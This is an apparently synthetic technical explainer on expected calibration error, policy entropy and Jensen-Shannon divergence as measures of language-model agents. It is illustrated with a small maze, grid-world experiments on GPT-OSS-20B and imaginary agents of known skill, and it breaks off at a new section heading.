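# Calibration error, policy entropy and divergence from the optimal policy as measures of language-model agents

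## Sequential decisions, confidence and the measures

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses a series of actions, such as moves in a maze, bets or commands to run. The task is sequential because each action changes the situation for the next choice. Evaluators count how often such agents succeed, and many also want to know how confident an agent is and how much its choices vary when it meets the same situation again. Three measures are common. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy. Policy entropy measures the spread of the agent's choices in one situation. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much those choices differ from those of a reference player, usually an optimal one.

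All three measures can be read as signs of competence. A good agent would then stay close to optimal play on easy tasks, and be less confident and vary its choices more on hard ones. Experiments with mazes, slot-machine problems, poker, chess, coding and household tasks test whether the measures follow task difficulty, and what we can infer about skill when they do.

The measures come from different fields. Calibration comes from weather forecasting and statistics. Brier published a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and Murphy split it into components in 1973. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) trace calibration from there through Dawid's "well-calibrated" forecaster of 1982 to machine learning, where Naeini and colleagues introduced the binned ECE in 2015. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used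 ECE to show that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. Policy entropy comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, where it indicates how much an agent still explores. JSD comes from information theory.

### A small maze

A nine-cell maze is enough to define the terms. The agent starts at A and has to reach G. The symbol # marks a wall, and the outer edge is closed.

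```
A _ _
_ # G
_ _ _
```

The state is the cell the agent is in. The actions are UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. A trajectory is one complete run, including its states, actions and outcome. If every move has a reward of −1, the return of a run is the sum of those rewards, so RIGHT, RIGHT, DOWN has a return of −3 and the route around the bottom has a return of −5.

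A policy gives the probability of each action in each state (or, in tasks where the past matters, after each history). An optimal policy has the highest achievable expected return. Here it goes RIGHT from the start. In the cell just below the start, UP and DOWN are equally good, so the evaluator must choose how to divide the probability between them. Regret is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one. Opening with DOWN has a regret of two points, because even the shortest remaining route makes the total five moves. Opening with UP, into the wall, has a regret of one.

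In the grid worlds of *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives the whole grid as text at every step, writes out some reasoning and then emits one of the four actions. It gets no record of its earlier moves, so it has only the current state to work from. The program samples the text at random, so the reasoning differs from run to run, and the action may too. The model never outputs a table of action probabilities, so the evaluator has to estimate both the policy and the confidence.

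### Three sources of confidence

One way to measure an agent's confidence in an action is to repeat the run and count how often the agent takes that action. If the agent opens with RIGHT in eight runs out of ten, its action-frequency confidence in RIGHT is 0.8. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated policies this way in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The method needs many runs, and ten runs can only give confidence in steps of 0.1.

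Token-probability confidence needs a single run. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the evaluator uses the probability of the token that names the action. Arghal and colleagues rejected this source of confidence because a reasoning model has usually settled on an action before it reaches the action token, whose probability is by then close to 1. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied the same effect in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and concluded that the decision token merely extracts a decision already present in the reasoning. A probability near 1 therefore shows how strongly that particular reasoning supports the action. In another run, the model might reason its way to a different action and assign it an equally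 high probability.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes out when asked. It works with any model, including those whose vendors hide the token probabilities, but the numbers are crude. In March 2026, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on three sets of questions. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

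A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small Qwen2.5 models (up to 7 billion parameters) for their confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a correct answer and a loss of two for a wrong one. The rank correlations between formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25, where 1 would mean the same ordering of questions. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical responses. In 27% of those cases they passed when allowed to, although under that scoring answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. In the same experiment, stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with both the agreement among repeated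 answers and a signal decoded from the model's internal activity, so a report of "confidence" is missing important information if it doesn't name the source.

A confidence measure must also specify whether it means confidence that the current step is right or confidence that the whole run will succeed. If the maze run has a limit of six moves, the agent can still succeed after mistakenly opening with DOWN, but with a limit of four, that mistake makes failure certain. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying the step confidences does not in general give the confidence for the run.

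### Spread and distance

Policy entropy in a state $s$ is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log_2 \pi(a\mid s).$$

The agent that opens with RIGHT eight times in ten and DOWN twice has an entropy of $0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 = 0.72$ bits. Four equally likely actions would give 2 bits, the maximum for this maze. An agent that always opens with the same action has an entropy of zero, whether that action is RIGHT or DOWN.

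"Policy entropy" has a second meaning in the training of language models, where the "action" is usually the next token and the entropy is averaged over all the tokens of a response, as in *No Free Lunch* (2025). The two quantities are not interchangeable, because a model can have high token entropy from phrasing its reasoning in many ways and still go RIGHT every time.

To bring in the question of which action the agent favours, the evaluator compares its policy $p$ with a reference policy $q$. The basic tool is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

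$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree. It has two awkward features for this purpose. It depends on the order of its arguments, and it becomes infinite when $p$ gives some probability to an action that $q$ never takes. Optimal policies rule out many actions altogether, so this happens constantly. With $p = (0.8, 0.2)$ for RIGHT and DOWN, and the optimal $q = (1, 0)$, the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is infinite, while that of $q$ from $p$ is $\log_2(1/0.8) = 0.32$ bits.

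JSD avoids both problems by comparing each policy with their average, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

In the example $m = (0.9, 0.1)$, the two terms are 0.064 and 0.152 bits, and the JSD is 0.11 bits. Identical policies give 0 and policies with no action in common give 1 bit. The agent that always goes DOWN and the agent that always walks UP into the wall are therefore both at the maximum distance of 1 bit, although the second agent's regret is half as large. JSD measures how much the probabilities differ but not how much reward is lost as a result, which regret measures.

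Papers differ in their units and in what "JSD" stands for. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) uses natural logarithms, so the maximum divergence is 0.69 instead of 1. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "JSD" for the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence, so the 0.11 above would become 0.33.

Arghal and colleagues average both entropy and JSD over every state the agent visited in a maze, including states it reached only once or twice.

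### Calibration and discrimination

A set of confidence values is calibrated when, among all the predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% turn out right, and likewise at every other level. Real samples are too small to check every level, so ECE sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions:

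$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An agent might make ten predictions that a step is right, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.6. If four of the first five and two of the second five come true, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. Each group has a weight of one half, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15.

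To calculate ECE with action-frequency confidence, Arghal and colleagues treat every move the agent made as a prediction, which is right if the move was optimal. Its confidence is the move's frequency in that state. At the start of the small maze, eight moves have confidence 0.8 and are all right, and two have confidence 0.2 and are both wrong, so the ECE is 0.2. A given move in a given state is either always optimal or never optimal, so the confidences can be calibrated only over a pool of many states, where moves with frequency 0.8 could be optimal in 80% of cases.

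The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2.$$

For the ten predictions the squared differences add up to 2.25, which gives 0.225. Lower is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half.

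$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0) + \tfrac12 P(c_i = c_j \mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)$$

The ten predictions contain six successes and four failures, which gives 24 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the same confidence in 10 and the lower confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is $(12 + 5)/24 = 0.71$, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

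A forecaster that knows only that six in ten steps succeed might state a confidence of 0.6 for every step. All its predictions would then fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five steps, 0.6 for the other five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every step | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

By ECE the second forecaster is perfect, and it is useless for picking out the steps that will fail. Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows where the difference lies:

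$$\mathrm{BS} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.025 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin is from the overall success rate, and is 0.04 for the first and 0 for the second. The uncertainty term, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, depends only on the success rate, so it is the same for both. The first forecaster has a larger calibration error, but its higher resolution more than offsets this.

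Language models do produce confidence of the second kind. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, November 2026) compared several scores for the answers of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. The confidence that the model wrote alongside its answer had an ECE of 0.07 and ranked answers little better than chance. A small classifier trained on the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of about 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.5, filtering by the model's written confidence accepted nearly every answer, and 82% of the accepted answers were right, barely more than without a filter. Filtering by the classifier accepted 76% of the correct answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. The classifier's Brier score was still 0.16, the same as that of a constant forecast, because its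 poor calibration cancelled the gain in resolution. A Brier score alone can therefore hide how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, just as an ECE alone can.

Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in October 2026 with their Qwen2.5 models, which answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, while agreement among ten sampled answers, a measure similar to action-frequency confidence, had an ECE of 0.068. But sampled agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate.

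Poor discrimination is the worse of the two defects. Alves and Vermeersch point out that a rescaling fitted afterwards can correct confidence that is uniformly too high, but no order-preserving rescaling can change the ranking of the predictions. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that such a rescaling therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. Even a respectable AUROC may be of limited use in practice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation with calibrated confidence and an AUROC of 0.71, in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the correct answers.

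ECE can also improve when confidence barely changes. Yaldiz and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B answered 67.5% of a set of common-sense questions correctly, with token-probability confidence mostly near 1. Its ECE was 29.9 percentage points, close to its error rate of 32.5%. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 73.7% and lowered ECE to 24.4 points, though the confidence values hardly changed. When confidence is near 1 throughout, ECE is close to the error rate, so it rises as tasks get harder.

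*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of confidence values together with a set of tasks. Values that are calibrated on the whole set can be poorly calibrated on parts of it, such as the easy or the hard tasks. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy mazes and 30% of hard ones, and states a confidence of 0.6 for all of them. The ECE is zero over equal numbers of easy and hard mazes, but it is 0.3 on each group alone, because the agent is underconfident on the easy mazes and overconfident on the hard ones.

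### How bins change the result

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Suppose that four of the five predictions at 0.6 in the earlier example had come true instead of two. With separate bins for 0.9 and 0.6, the ECE is still 0.15, because the predictions at 0.9 are overconfident by 0.1 and those at 0.6 are underconfident by 0.2. If a single bin holds all the predictions, its mean confidence is 0.75 and its accuracy is 0.8, so the errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.05. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, sampling noise aside, binning can only lower the apparent calibration error.

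Very narrow bins bring the noise back. If the original ten confidences differed slightly and each fell into its own bin, every bin would have an accuracy of 0 or 1 and the ECE would rise from 0.15 to 0.39. No number of bins in between is neutral, and practice varies. Arghal and colleagues use ten bins. Dai and Wang use ten of equal width by default, many of which stay empty when a model mostly writes 95 or 100. Yaldiz and colleagues put the same number of predictions in each bin. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a classifier instead of using a histogram.

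These choices can affect ECE as much as the differences under study. On the same data, the signal that Ghosh and colleagues decoded from the models' internal activity had an ECE of 0.034 with ten bins and 0.050 with fifteen. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 with ten bins and 0.037 with fifteen, so the decoded signal looked about as well calibrated with ten bins but clearly worse with fifteen. A difference of one or two hundredths between agents, or between easy and hard tasks, is weak evidence unless it remains when the bins change.

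### Entropy converted into confidence

Zhao, Chen and Su (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?*, convert entropy $H$ into a confidence value with the formula $1/(1+H)$, which gives 1 for zero entropy and falls towards 0 as entropy grows. The result lies between 0 and 1 but is not a probability of being correct. The agent that always opens with DOWN would get a confidence of 1, although it is always wrong. The value also depends on the unit of entropy. The agent that opens with RIGHT in 80% of runs would get 0.58 if the evaluator measures entropy in bits and 0.67 with natural logarithms.

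Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They call the formula a surrogate, warn against comparing its values across models or across tasks of different length, and describe the ECE they compute from it as a measure of how well low entropy coincides with correct answers. Interpreted that way, their 2026 results are still informative. Averaged over five Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of at most 8 billion parameters, this ECE was 0.11 on grade-school arithmetic and 0.63 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. It follows difficulty closely, largely because accuracy collapsed on the hard problems while the entropy-derived scores stayed too high. The higher ECE on those problems therefore reflects how poorly entropy warned of failure.

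## Grid-world navigation as mazes get harder

Mazes are convenient for testing whether the measures track difficulty, because an evaluator can gradually enlarge a maze or add walls, and an algorithm can compute the best move in every cell. Arghal and colleagues used such mazes to test whether a language model pursues the goal it is given. They expected an agent with a goal and limited ability to perform steadily worse as the maze gets harder, and about equally well after changes that don't affect difficulty.

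The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It is much weaker than the best models of December 2026. All results below are for this model unless another is named.

### How the experiment worked

The agent saw the whole maze as text before every move. The mazes were square, with 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 cells to a side, and had six wall densities. Density 0 is an open room, and density 1 is a maze with only one route between any two cells. For each of the 30 combinations, Arghal and colleagues generated ten random mazes and ran the agent ten times in each, for a total of 300 mazes and 3,000 runs. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had made one and a half times as many moves as the shortest route required. This limit cut off runs in which the agent was stuck moving back and forth.

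The temperature, which controls how randomly the model samples its text, was 0.7. Reasoning effort was low because at higher settings the model did not finish reasoning about large, dense mazes within 10,000 tokens. The results therefore describe a small model at low reasoning effort.

The researchers estimated the agent's policy in each maze from its action frequencies, pooled over the ten runs in that maze. They computed the optimal policy with A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly extends the route with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. They estimated the remaining steps by the Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal. This never exceeds the true distance, so A* always finds a shortest route. Where several moves were equally good, the optimal policy divided the probability equally among them.

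The entropy and JSD of a maze are averages over the cells the agent visited, and ECE pools all the moves it made there.

### Accuracy, entropy and divergence

The share of optimal moves fell with each increase in size or density. Arghal and colleagues averaged the results for each size over all densities, and the results for each density over all sizes.

| Cells per side | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
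| Optimal moves | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal moves | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Accuracy declines unevenly. It drops by 11 points between sizes 9 and 11 but by only 0.7 points between 13 and 15. The largest drop, almost 18 points, comes at the last step in density, when the loops disappear and a wrong turn leads into a dead end.

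Policy entropy and JSD both rose with size and density. Arghal and colleagues concluded that the agent became less optimal and more uncertain in harder mazes. The two trends are not independent evidence, though, because both come from the same action counts as the accuracy. The connection is easy to calculate for a cell where one move is optimal and the agent sometimes makes one particular wrong move instead:

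| Frequency of the optimal move | Entropy (bits) | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As long as the agent is right more than half the time, entropy and JSD both rise with the error rate. Once it is wrong more often than right, entropy falls while JSD keeps rising. GPT-OSS-20B made optimal moves two thirds of the time even at the highest density, so on average it stayed in the range where both measures rise. An agent that settled firmly on wrong moves in hard mazes would have shown falling entropy.

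The rise in entropy with wall density is still informative, because the agent's choices became more varied as the number of optimal moves fell. In an open room with the goal above and to the right, UP and RIGHT are equally good, and a perfect agent can divide its choices between them without lengthening its path. In a maze without loops, every cell has exactly one best move, so a perfect agent would have an entropy of zero.

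Ties also explain why the mean JSD was above zero in open rooms, where every move was optimal. An agent that always goes UP when UP and RIGHT are equally good has a JSD of 0.31 bits from a reference policy that splits probability evenly between them, but zero regret.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated ECE but found that it added no insight beyond the other measures. In their figure it stays low, ranging from a few hundredths up to about 0.1 across maze sizes and up to about 0.15 across densities. At the highest density, it is well below the error rate of one third. This can happen when the agent repeats correct moves more consistently than wrong ones, so the wrong ones get low confidence, or when overconfident and underconfident moves cancel within a bin. The averages do not distinguish these cases.

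Distance from the goal had a similar effect to size and density. As the distance grew to 20 steps, accuracy fell roughly linearly and JSD rose. Beyond 20 steps, the estimates are noisy. An agent can be far from the goal only in a large or winding maze, so this trend partly reflects the effects of size and density. When the researchers separated the three factors, distance had a significant effect only in the larger mazes.

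### Changes that leave the difficulty alone

The second part of the prediction was that the agent should do equally well in mazes that look different but are equally hard. Arghal and colleagues rotated each maze by 90 degrees, mirrored it, exchanged its rows and columns, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes affects the maze's size, wall density or shortest route length.

Each altered set of mazes was compared with the 300 originals using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences lean in one direction. The published table covers success rate and accuracy for each of the four changes, and none of these eight comparisons was significant (p-values from 0.18 to 0.95). The paper's text extends this finding to all the metrics, but the table has no results for entropy, JSD or ECE.

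A non-significant difference does not prove that two results are equal. For that, the researchers would have to decide how large a difference they could ignore and then show that the data rule out anything larger.

The test could also miss a strong bias. An agent might do well when the goal is to its right and badly when it is to its left. If starts and goals are placed at random, mirroring makes about half the mazes easier for this agent and half harder, so the differences cancel and the test finds nothing. The absolute differences would reveal the bias if they were larger than the differences between repeated runs in the same maze.

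In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine language models in text mazes and observed a preference for moving UP and RIGHT that could trap an agent in a loop.

### Useless keys

Arghal and colleagues next added objects to the maze. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. The agent picked up the key by walking onto it, and the door then opened automatically. GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

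In another version, the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, and 97.2% of its moves were optimal. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have seen a difference of 1.5 percentage points but not its cause.

A preference can also have no effect on accuracy. In a third maze, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Every step along either route counts as optimal, so per-action accuracy doesn't measure a preference between them. Accuracy was 76.0% with the key and 74.3% in a matching maze without it.

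A preference between two equally good moves raises JSD only slightly. If an agent chooses one of them 67% of the time, the JSD from an even split is about 0.02 bits in the one cell where the routes diverge, and averaging over all the other cells lowers it further.

The published comparison does not include how often the agent takes the same route when the key is absent, so part of the 67.3% could be a preference for that side of the maze. The overlap between runs with and without the key was low, which suggests that the key changed the agent's behaviour, although runs at a temperature of 0.7 also differ from each other by chance. Arghal and colleagues also report that the key lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, but with about 100 runs in each maze, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

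Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained at length how keys and doors work.

### Errors that fit a mistaken map

An agent can make a wrong move because it misread the maze, or because it read the maze correctly but chose badly. Accuracy and JSD do not distinguish between these errors.

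To separate them, Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the model's representation of the maze from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether each cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They took the activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason.

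The probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, and its maps were blurred. Arghal and colleagues report that in the largest mazes, the cell it rated most likely to be the goal was correct only 20% of the time, though on average that cell was less than two cells from the goal.

The researchers then calculated the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map.

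The nine-cell maze from the previous section shows how this can happen. Opening with DOWN is a mistake there, because the route around the bottom takes five moves instead of three. If the decoded map put the goal one cell lower, in the bottom right corner, both routes would take four moves and DOWN would be as good as RIGHT. The JSD from the true optimum is the same whether the agent has misplaced the goal or chosen badly, so an evaluator cannot distinguish the two errors from JSD alone.

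Some of the 57.9% may be coincidence. A wrong move can look right on an inaccurate map by luck, especially in a fairly open maze, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The proportion was 88.4% at a wall density of 0.2, where errors were rare, and 37.4% at a density of 1, where they were most common. It is hard to say how much of this is coincidence without a comparison against randomly blurred maps.

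The decoded maps also explained the agent's moves less well than the real mazes did. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9% in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues attributed this to reducing a blurred position to a single cell. When they considered several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real mazes. But more candidate positions make more moves count as optimal, so some of that improvement was inevitable.

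The probe decodes the map before the model reasons, but the model chooses its action afterward, so it may have corrected its representation of the maze in between. Maps decoded after the reasoning were less accurate, with 60% of cells correct compared with 75% before. The researchers think that by then the activations mainly represent the next move.

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a maze in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the choice of action only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at the text of the maze or directly before the action. Replacing activations in a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. They describe their results as largely correlational. The 57.9% is best understood as the share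 of errors that a mistaken map could account for, since the experiment does not establish that the map caused them.

### Hidden cells and newer models

In all these mazes the agent could see everything. Arghal and colleagues also tested mazes in which it saw only the cells within a radius of three, though cells it had already seen stayed visible. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Neither higher reasoning effort nor a record of its earlier reasoning helped. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model of late 2025, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes. It reasoned mostly about its current position and too little about its past moves.

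These were informal observations without success rates, and the researchers dropped this part of the study. They show only how particular models behaved in one set-up. Other set-ups gave better results. Sandfuchs and colleagues reported in April 2026 that reasoning models, including GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, reliably reached the goal in three partly hidden mazes, though by longer routes than necessary.

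The two findings are compatible. Sandfuchs's agents had 400 moves for mazes with a shortest route of 24 to 26 moves, so they could make many unnecessary moves and still reach the goal. They also received only the current and previous maps, because longer histories had led to confusion and loops, whereas the agents in the earlier trials received the full conversation.

How often a model retraces its steps doesn't reliably show how capable it is. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) let models undo moves in spatial puzzles. The weaker models often did, and some solved more puzzles as a result. The stronger ones, including GPT-OSS-120B, rarely used the option and did no better with it.

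The best models of late 2026 are far more capable in interactive grid games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In November 2026, *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models released that autumn still scored close to zero, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%.

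Such scores depend heavily on what the model can carry over from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7% in September 2026 when it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the set-up also preserved its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same effect in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which struggled to learn during a game when the program discarded its reasoning. An agent's measured policy therefore depends on both the model and the program that runs it.

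With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that in another set-up, where the model could run code, it wrote its own maze solver for a game with guards and patrols. An agent with such a tool can calculate a route through a visible maze much as A* does, so its moves could match the optimal policy in a maze of any size.

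ARC-AGI-3 does not show how these models would perform in mazes with hidden cells. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) argues that ARC-AGI-3's games are effectively fully visible and do not require the player to keep a lasting record of what is out of sight.

Late-2026 models still fail in some mazes. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) showed models 50 mazes as pictures without explaining what the keys and switches did. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18 of 100 runs between them, and neither solved any of the 35 mazes in which a switch opened a gate. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6-27B succeeded in 6 of 150 runs between them.

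Part of the problem is reading the picture. In a preliminary trial with the three other models, removing the text description of the maze cut the number of solved runs from 27 to 5 out of 45. But these models also stood on a working switch in 38 of the 105 runs that had one, and flipped a switch only twice. They reached the right cell but failed to discover what the switch was for. The keys caused less trouble, which the paper attributes to colour, since a key's use is easier to guess when it matches a door.

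## The grid-world measures applied to agents of known skill

In the maze experiments, GPT-OSS-20B made fewer optimal moves as the mazes got harder, while its policy entropy and JSD rose. Applying the measures to agents of known skill can show what affects them. The agents below are imaginary, and their scores were calculated for this report from the definitions that Arghal and colleagues used.

### One best move

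Suppose that each cell has exactly one optimal move out of four, and that the agent visits each cell many times. An agent that moves at random takes each move 25% of the time, so every move has an action-frequency confidence of 0.25. Its accuracy is also 0.25, because a quarter of its moves are optimal. The ECE is therefore zero, even though the agent ignores the maze.

Its entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. For the JSD, the agent's policy is $p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$, the optimal policy is $q = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and their average is $m = (0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125)$. Then

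$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) = 0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.625} + 0.75\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.125} = 0.420,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m) = \log_2\frac{1}{0.625} = 0.678,$$

and the JSD is the mean of the two, 0.549 bits.

An agent that always makes the same wrong move has an entropy of zero, like the perfect agent. Its JSD is 1 bit, and its ECE is 1 because it has a confidence of 1 in moves that are never right.

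### Two equally good moves

Where UP and RIGHT are equally good, a perfect agent might choose each with probability 0.5. Its moves are then all optimal but each has a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.5. Its entropy is 1 bit, and its JSD from the evenly split reference policy is zero. A perfect agent that always goes UP has an ECE and an entropy of zero, but a JSD of 0.311 bits.

| Best moves in the cell | Agent | Optimal moves | ECE | Entropy (bits) | JSD (bits) |
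|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Always makes the best move | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | Best move 80%, one wrong move 20% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| One | Random | 25% | 0 | 2 | 0.549 |
| One | Always makes the same wrong move | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two | Always makes the same good move | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Two | Tosses a coin between the good moves | 100% | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Two | Random | 50% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.311 |

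The random agent has a better ECE than an agent that is right four times out of five. Where two moves are equally good, the random agent has exactly the same JSD as the perfect agent that always goes UP. The random agent's ECE also improves as the maze gets harder. If the agent visits all cells equally often, its ECE is about 0.2 in an empty room, where most cells have two best moves, and zero in a maze without loops, where every cell has one best move.

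Language models show the same effect on factual questions. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, wrote 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers each. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, answered 48.0% of the single-answer questions and 61.7% of the six-answer questions correctly, but its confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers, fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. The drop was almost three times as large as for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so alternates among more of them, which would lower its measured confidence.

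For measuring skill, the simplest repair is to add up the probability that the agent gives to all the optimal moves:

$$x(s) = \sum_{a \in A^*(s)} \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $A^*(s)$ is the set of optimal moves in state $s$. Both perfect agents score 1 and the random agent scores 0.5. The per-action accuracy of Arghal and colleagues already works this way, and Okcu and colleagues also count any planner-optimal move as correct. Scoring against a single reference action is less informative. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) acknowledges that, where several actions are equally good, agreement with the reference is only a lower bound on the quality of a step. The coin-tossing agent would agree with it half the time.

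An evaluator who wants to keep JSD can compare the agent with the closest optimal policy instead of the evenly split one. The closest policy divides its probability among the good moves in the same proportions as the agent does. The result is

$$\mathrm{JSD}_{\min} = \tfrac12\left[\log_2\frac{2}{1+x} + x\log_2\frac{2x}{1+x} + 1 - x\right].$$

This gives zero for both perfect agents and 0.311 bits for the random one. But it depends only on $x$, so in any single cell it is just accuracy on a different scale.

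The calibration measure is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the different answers the model gave, assuming that improbable answers contribute little. In a maze with four moves, adding up the frequencies of every move the agent made always gives 1. Adding up only the frequencies of the optimal moves requires knowing which moves are optimal, so the result measures the agent's skill and not its confidence. An evaluator could instead ask the agent how likely its move is to be one of the best, which would replace confidence measured from action frequencies with stated confidence.

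### Cells with few visits

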